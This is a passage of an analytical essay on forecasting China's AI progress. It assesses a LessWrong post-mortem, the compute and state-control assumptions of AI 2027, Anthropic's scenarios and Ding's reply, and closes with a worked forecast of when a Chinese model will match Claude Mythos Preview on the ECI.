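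The best warning of R1 was DeepSeek's technical report on V3, published in English a few weeks earlier. Forecasters therefore missed the warning mainly because they weren't paying attention, not because they lacked a translation. A forecaster who had followed Chinese interviews would have had a reason to read the report the day it appeared.

### Testing the LessWrong post-mortem

*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* accuses "prominent community voices" of systematically underestimating China's abilities, its interest in AI and its capacity to advance under state control. The charge is partly fair. Leahy's remark has not held up, but he replied that it described the race two years earlier, that others had joined since, and that his more recent podcast appearances reflected the change.

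Several of the post's other examples are weaker than they look. It quotes a LessWrong user, Eva_B, as saying that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" in competing to build AGI. The original sentence, in *The AGI race between the US and China doesn't exist*, continues with "primarily via scaling Large Language Models", and Eva_B explained that "China" meant the state. Cutting those words turns a claim about one method into a claim about AGI in general. The full sentence hasn't fared well either, since Moonshot has trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. However, R1 and Kimi K3 came from private companies, so they are weak evidence about what the state wanted.

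Garrison, who was also on the list, had not made a forecast but had pointed out that a 793-page report to Congress gave no evidence for a commissioner's claim that China was racing towards AGI. He accepted that some of Gwern's argument no longer held up and thought DeepSeek had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI.

The post-mortem's examples were also chosen after the outcome was known, in a search mainly for people who had underestimated China. Others had overestimated it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2021 a US national security commission warned that China's plans, resources and progress "should concern all Americans". Given the lag that Ding found for models of that period, it was easy to take such warnings too far. A fair test would collect every prominent forecast from a given year before checking which came true.

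In the discussion, the author erred in the other direction, claiming that China had "obviously caught up" and was "now in the lead". The author cited a 2018 newspaper article about Beijing's goal of leading by 2030 as evidence that people should have known, which confuses an ambition with an achievement. The claim of a lead also conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that every frontier model up to December 2025 was American.

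The post-mortem is right that many forum writers expected Chinese laboratories to matter less than they do. It doesn't show that those writers were wrong about the government's intentions, or that a pause in Western AI development would be pointless. One reader made a similar distinction, accepting China's technical progress as an observed fact but calling the conclusion about pausing "your own theory".

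### What *AI 2027* assumed about China

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that China would have about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. They measured computing power in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's processing speed relative to that of Nvidia's H100. They expected China's stock to double in a year, from 1.5 million to 3 million H100-equivalents. Two million Huawei chips would add 800,000, smuggled chips 450,000 and legal imports 250,000.

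The supporting calculations come from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Dean estimated who owned the world's chips using the research firm Omdia's server spending figures, as reported by the Financial Times, Epoch AI's estimates, and the announced budgets of American companies. These sources are much better for the United States than for China. Dean filled the gap with judgement, for example by assuming that Chinese companies used about half of the computing power owned outside China and the United States, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore.

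That last assumption looks right in late 2026, when laboratories such as Moonshot rely heavily on offshore computing. Dean's forecast of the world total, 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, was also close. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then.

China's share is harder to check. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It says 1.6 million would be most of China's AI computing power, so China's other chips must have come to less than that. Adding the median for smuggled chips gives China a total of at most about 2.3 million, or 11 percent of the world's 20 million. The scenario's figures imply a little over 2 million for that date, which is within this limit, but the true number could be much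 lower.

*AI 2027* probably overestimated Huawei's chip production, which it expected to reach two million chips between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses a "very aggressive" assumption of 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 and two million in 2026. Half of each year's output comes to only 1.4 million. Some critics thought instead that the scenario gave Huawei too little attention. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* includes a complaint that the compute forecast didn't mention Huawei's hardware, although the notes to *AI 2027* counted Huawei as the largest source of new chips.

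The scenario's assumptions about state control have been the least accurate. In the scenario, China's leader begins nationalising AI research in mid-2026, one group of companies led by DeepCent has almost half the country's AI computing power, and over 80 percent of new chips go to a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. A later post, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, assumed a national project with 10 percent of the world's computing power.

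The real laboratories were still competing for chips and customers at the end of 2026. Z.ai had sold shares in Hong Kong. Moonshot was preparing to do the same and was looking for computing power in Europe, which suggests that Beijing was not pooling chips for it. The state has acquired part of DeepSeek and introduced export registration, but both fall far short of a merger. The authors expected the companies to begin by sharing ideas, and they do, but through published papers and weights that are available to anyone.

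Garrison suggested using the Tianwan zone as a test of whether a government is racing to AGI, since moving most of a country's chips to one project would be hard to explain otherwise. By that standard, there was no sign of a Chinese state race in 2026. A project with half of China's 3 million H100-equivalents would have had 1.5 million, fewer than the 1.7 million that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

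*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicts that weights will be stolen in early 2027. Dean based this on security levels from the research organisation RAND, anonymous polls at AI security workshops and the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. He assumed that Chinese intelligence would have compromised up to 1 percent of the roughly 2,000 key staff at the leading American company in 2026, which would mean up to about 20 informants. The estimate depends heavily on whether an AI company in 2026 resembles a wartime weapons project.

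Dean's polls are the closest thing to a panel forecast in this record. Most respondents expected a state to steal a frontier American model before 2030, so nobody can score the polls yet. The distillation allegations of 2026 should not count as confirming that forecast, because collecting Claude's answers doesn't give a laboratory Claude's weights. But they do show that China had an easier way to learn from American models than the theft the scenario depended on.

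### Anthropic's two scenarios and Ding's reply

Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones. It thought the United States might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped distillation. If the United States did nothing, Chinese models would be level or a few months behind, and China could gain an advantage by putting them to use faster.

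Anthropic doesn't show how it got from these policies to a number of months, but the computing figures allow a rough check. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the American share of performance at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent, in a dataset of 500 systems whose performance had doubled every nine months. At that rate, a fivefold advantage equals 21 months of growth, yet Chinese models were only about seven months behind, so each month of lead in ability corresponded to about three months of computing growth. Anthropic cites a study that expects an elevenfold advantage under tighter controls, which equals 31 months of growth. If the same ratio still holds, the lead would be about ten months. Blocking distillation might add enough to reach Anthropic's range, but the upper end looks ambitious.

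The paper's claims about chips are its best supported. Anthropic says Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, the same figures the Council on Foreign Relations reached with its generous assumptions. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei below 4 percent in 2026 and says it could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory chips.

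Anthropic is less even-handed with Chinese sources. It suggests that state media call export controls futile in order to influence Washington, but it relies on a state-owned outlet for the claim that distillation is a "back door" for Chinese laboratories. Anthropic gives no rule for deciding when to trust state media, which may be right in one case and wrong in the other.

Ding replied about two weeks later in his newsletter, ChinAI. Many of his objections are about AI in general, so better information about China could not resolve them.

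| Question | Anthropic | Ding | Subject of the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will transformative AI arrive? | By 2028 | The date keeps moving; Dario Amodei had said 2026 or 2027 | Speed of AI progress |
| How soon can an army use a new AI capability? | In weeks | Electricity took decades to change armies | Speed of adoption |
| If models are equally good, will China adopt them faster? | It could | Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate | China |
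| Must a Chinese laboratory hand the state a model that finds software flaws? | The Party would get first access | The law on reporting flaws is ambiguous | China |
| Does a close race make AI less safe? | It could | One theoretical model finds that more competitors can sometimes help | Effects of competition |

Ding gives no estimate of his own for the gap, so he could accept a 12-month American lead in 2028 and still think Anthropic's policy mistaken. He argues that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a short lead is worth less and the drawbacks of chip controls, such as a faster Chinese effort to make advanced chips at home, matter more.

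A reader of the newsletter objected that Ding doesn't take seriously the prospect that AI will improve massively in a short time, particularly because it might speed up AI research. Ding does discuss this, using the example of an OpenAI project in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. They had to reorganise their work, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor output. Ding infers that whole economies will adjust slowly.

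The objection is strong when applied to the gap between laboratories. A team of three can change its habits much faster than an army can, and AI research happens in small software teams like that one. Anthropic also reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Ding's history of electricity is a better guide to how long factories and armies will take to adopt AI. A forecaster could reasonably accept part of each side's argument and expect fast progress in the laboratories but slow effects on national power.

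The United States has required licences for large offshore rentals since November, which is part of Anthropic's preferred policy. Anthropic's forecast will have failed if Washington enforces its controls and distillation becomes rare, but Chinese models are still only six months behind in 2028.

### From advice to a worked forecast

Ding tells his students to consider how someone with an opposing view would answer their research question, and then either concede some points or answer the counter-arguments. His treatment of Wu Dao 2.0 suggests also checking whether a paper and a usable service back up an announcement. Hsu's transcript shows why it is useful to trace a striking claim to its original source. A sensible way to forecast capabilities is to start from test scores, then ask whether each of the other sources gives a reason to change the projected rate of progress.

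Take the date when a Chinese model will reach 161 points on the ECI, the estimated level of Claude Mythos Preview. The starting point is scaling01's estimate of 155.5 for Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, which leaves 5.5 points. The time needed is the distance divided by the yearly rate:

5.5 / 14 × 12 ≈ 4.7 months, and 5.5 / 10 × 12 = 6.6 months

The faster rate matches Epoch AI's figure for the whole frontier and scaling01's trend for Moonshot. The scores also support the slower one. Alibaba's Qwen3 had 145.3 points in July 2025, so Chinese models gained 10.2 points in the 356 days before Kimi K3, or about 10.5 a year. But Kimi K2.6 had 151.6 in April 2026, and the rate from there to Kimi K3 is more than 16 a year, so the choice of first and last model can change the rate by half.

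The starting score matters even more, as the dates for scaling01's 90 percent range show.

| ECI of Kimi K3 | 161 at 14 points a year | 161 at 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 153.9 | 17 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 |
| 155.5 | 6 December 2026 | 2 February 2027 |
| 158.2 | 27 September 2026 | 26 October 2026 |

Government rules and leaks are the strongest reason to move from 14 towards 10. Limits on offshore computing and better defences against distillation should slow Chinese laboratories, and a source has blamed those defences for part of GLM-5.5's delay. But many existing offshore rentals can continue until February, so a forecaster should lower the rate mainly for 2027. Huawei's shrinking share of chip production also justifies a lower rate mainly for that year. Limited revenue is another reason to choose the slower rate. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn only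 about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which limits how much computing they can rent.

Interviews support adjusting the forecast in either direction. Liang told investors that Chinese laboratories would have their shortage of expert data fairly well under control within a year, which supports a faster rate by mid-2027. A person familiar with Moonshot expected Kimi K4 only around the middle of 2027 if the company lost its overseas computing. Ability also rises in jumps, when a laboratory releases a model, so the line can cross 161 before any model does, by weeks or months.

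Policy documents should hardly change the rate unless the Chinese government backs them with a large transfer of chips to one laboratory, and even then only from the time that laboratory could train on the chips.

In early December 2026 the forecast was still open. Its central date was 6 December at 14 points a year and early February at 10. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the obvious candidate, but its 47 points on the revised Artificial Analysis index can't be converted into an ECI score. Epoch AI would have to score it, or another Chinese model, on the same scale as Mythos Preview to settle the question. A score of 161 or more for a model released by 6 December would favour the faster rate. If no Chinese model released by early February scores that high, even the slower rate will have been too optimistic from that starting score. In that case scaling01's national trend, which gives a date of 7 March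 2027, will look better.
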